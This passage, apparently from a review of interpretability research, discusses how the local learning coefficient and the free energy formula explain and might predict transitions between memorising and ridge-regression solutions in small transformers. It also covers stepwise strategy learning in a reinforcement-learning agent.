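A stronger use of the coefficient would be to explain why networks learn one solution before another. Carroll and colleagues tried this with 24 transformers of 2.65 million weights each, all starting from the same weights. The task was again regression from examples in the input, but the linear rules that generated the examples came from a fixed list, except for one network, which saw a new rule in every sequence. The length of the list, M, ranged from 1 to 32,768.

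A network can solve this task by memorising the M rules and working out which one fits the examples, or by using ridge regression, which works for any rule. Memorising gives a lower loss on the training distribution for any finite M, although the advantage shrinks as M grows.

The networks behaved differently depending on M:

- With very few rules, they went straight to memorising, though at M = 6 and 8 they moved partly towards ridge regression first.
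- With 16 to 128 rules, they first approached ridge regression and then switched to memorising. Their loss on new rules fell and then rose again. The turning point came at step 2,570 for M = 16 and at step 14,700 for M = 128.
- With 362 rules or more, they approached ridge regression and stayed there for all 150,000 steps. At M = 182 and 256, they ended between the two solutions.

Carroll and colleagues explain this with the free energy formula. When M is small, memorising has a lower loss and a lower λ, so ridge regression never has an advantage. When M is larger, memorising has a higher λ, so ridge regression should be favoured early and memorising later. As M grows further, memorising's loss advantage shrinks, so the switch to memorising should come later.

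If this is right, the coefficient of the memorising networks should start below that of ridge regression and rise above it at roughly the M where the temporary solution appears. The prediction could have failed, but estimates at the end of training did cross in this way. This is the best evidence in these studies that the balance of loss and complexity influences which solution a network learns first.

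The evidence still has gaps. The final checkpoints for small M were the ones where the sampler had not fully converged. This usually makes estimates too low, and the argument depends on these estimates being below the ridge value. The memorising networks' estimates also stopped rising above M = 32, although memorising more rules should take more complexity. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these networks had memorised the rules only approximately.

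Estimates made during training gave mixed results. For some of the smaller values of M in the middle range, the estimate spiked near the turning point, as expected when a network switches to a more complex solution. For larger M, the spike was weaker or absent. The estimate also fell later in all the networks, which may have hidden the effect. The coefficient would not have reliably revealed these switches, which were visible in the loss on new rules and in a map of the networks' predictions.

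The formula also predicts that, for any finite M, memorising should replace ridge regression given enough data, because memorising has the lower loss. This never happened above the threshold. Carroll and colleagues reach no firm conclusion about why, but they consider four reasons: the network may be too small to memorise so many rules, training may have been too short, the network may lose its ability to change, or gradient-based training may not follow the Bayesian pattern. Smaller networks had slightly lower thresholds, which suggests that size plays some part. Too little training seems less likely, because at M = 256 the loss on new rules reached its lowest point at step 29,700, with 120,000 steps left.

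Another explanation doesn't involve λ. Carroll and colleagues describe a model by Nguyen and Reddy of a similar classification task, in which the network learns to use the examples faster than it memorises. Both explanations predict a temporary general solution. One could test between them by changing the speed of learning without changing the solutions, for instance by giving different layers different learning rates. If the solutions then appeared in the reverse order, speed would be the better explanation.

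### From tracking to prediction

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research published in November, calls the evidence for the coefficient "largely retrospective", because researchers detect transitions and match them to known events only after training. It concludes that nobody has yet shown that the coefficient can predict a transition.

The method used for the transformers can't easily give advance warning, because a plateau is recognisable only once the curve has moved on, and smoothing uses estimates from later checkpoints. The peak before grokking is more promising as a warning, but it is recognisable as a peak only after the estimate falls. A fall alone would produce false alarms, since the regression transformer's estimate also fell for a long time without any sudden improvement.

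The reinforcement learning study proved a version of the free energy formula in which regret replaces loss, provided that no possible episode earns more than the best expected return from the same start. Before its experiments, it predicted that the agent would improve in sudden steps and that λ would rise at each one, and both happened. But the prediction gives only the direction of the change in λ, and the theory can also accommodate a fall. A lower loss can offset a rise in λ, and a fall in λ lowers the free energy directly. The formula rules out only a move to a solution with both higher loss and higher λ, which gradient descent would rarely make anyway.

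A sharper test would be whether the estimates predict which strategies a run visits. In the mouse experiments, every run skipped the middle strategy under some settings of the reward and the cheese's position. Under the free energy formula, two solutions tie when n/log n equals the difference in λ divided by the difference in regret. With the average λ estimates of 28.4, 126.2 and 328.7, the middle strategy is the most probable at some sample size only if the first drop in regret is more than 0.48 times the second. Researchers can calculate these regrets exactly for each setting, so they could use this condition to predict which runs skip the middle strategy.

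The regression transformers allow a similar test. The turning point came after about 2.6 million training sequences at M = 16 and about 15 million at M = 128. If each sequence counts as one sample, the formula can match these times only if the ratio of the difference in λ to the difference in loss is about 178,000 at M = 16 and 911,000 at M = 128. Carroll and colleagues compared only the general trend. Their estimates, made at nβ = 30, are too coarse for a numerical forecast at these sample sizes.
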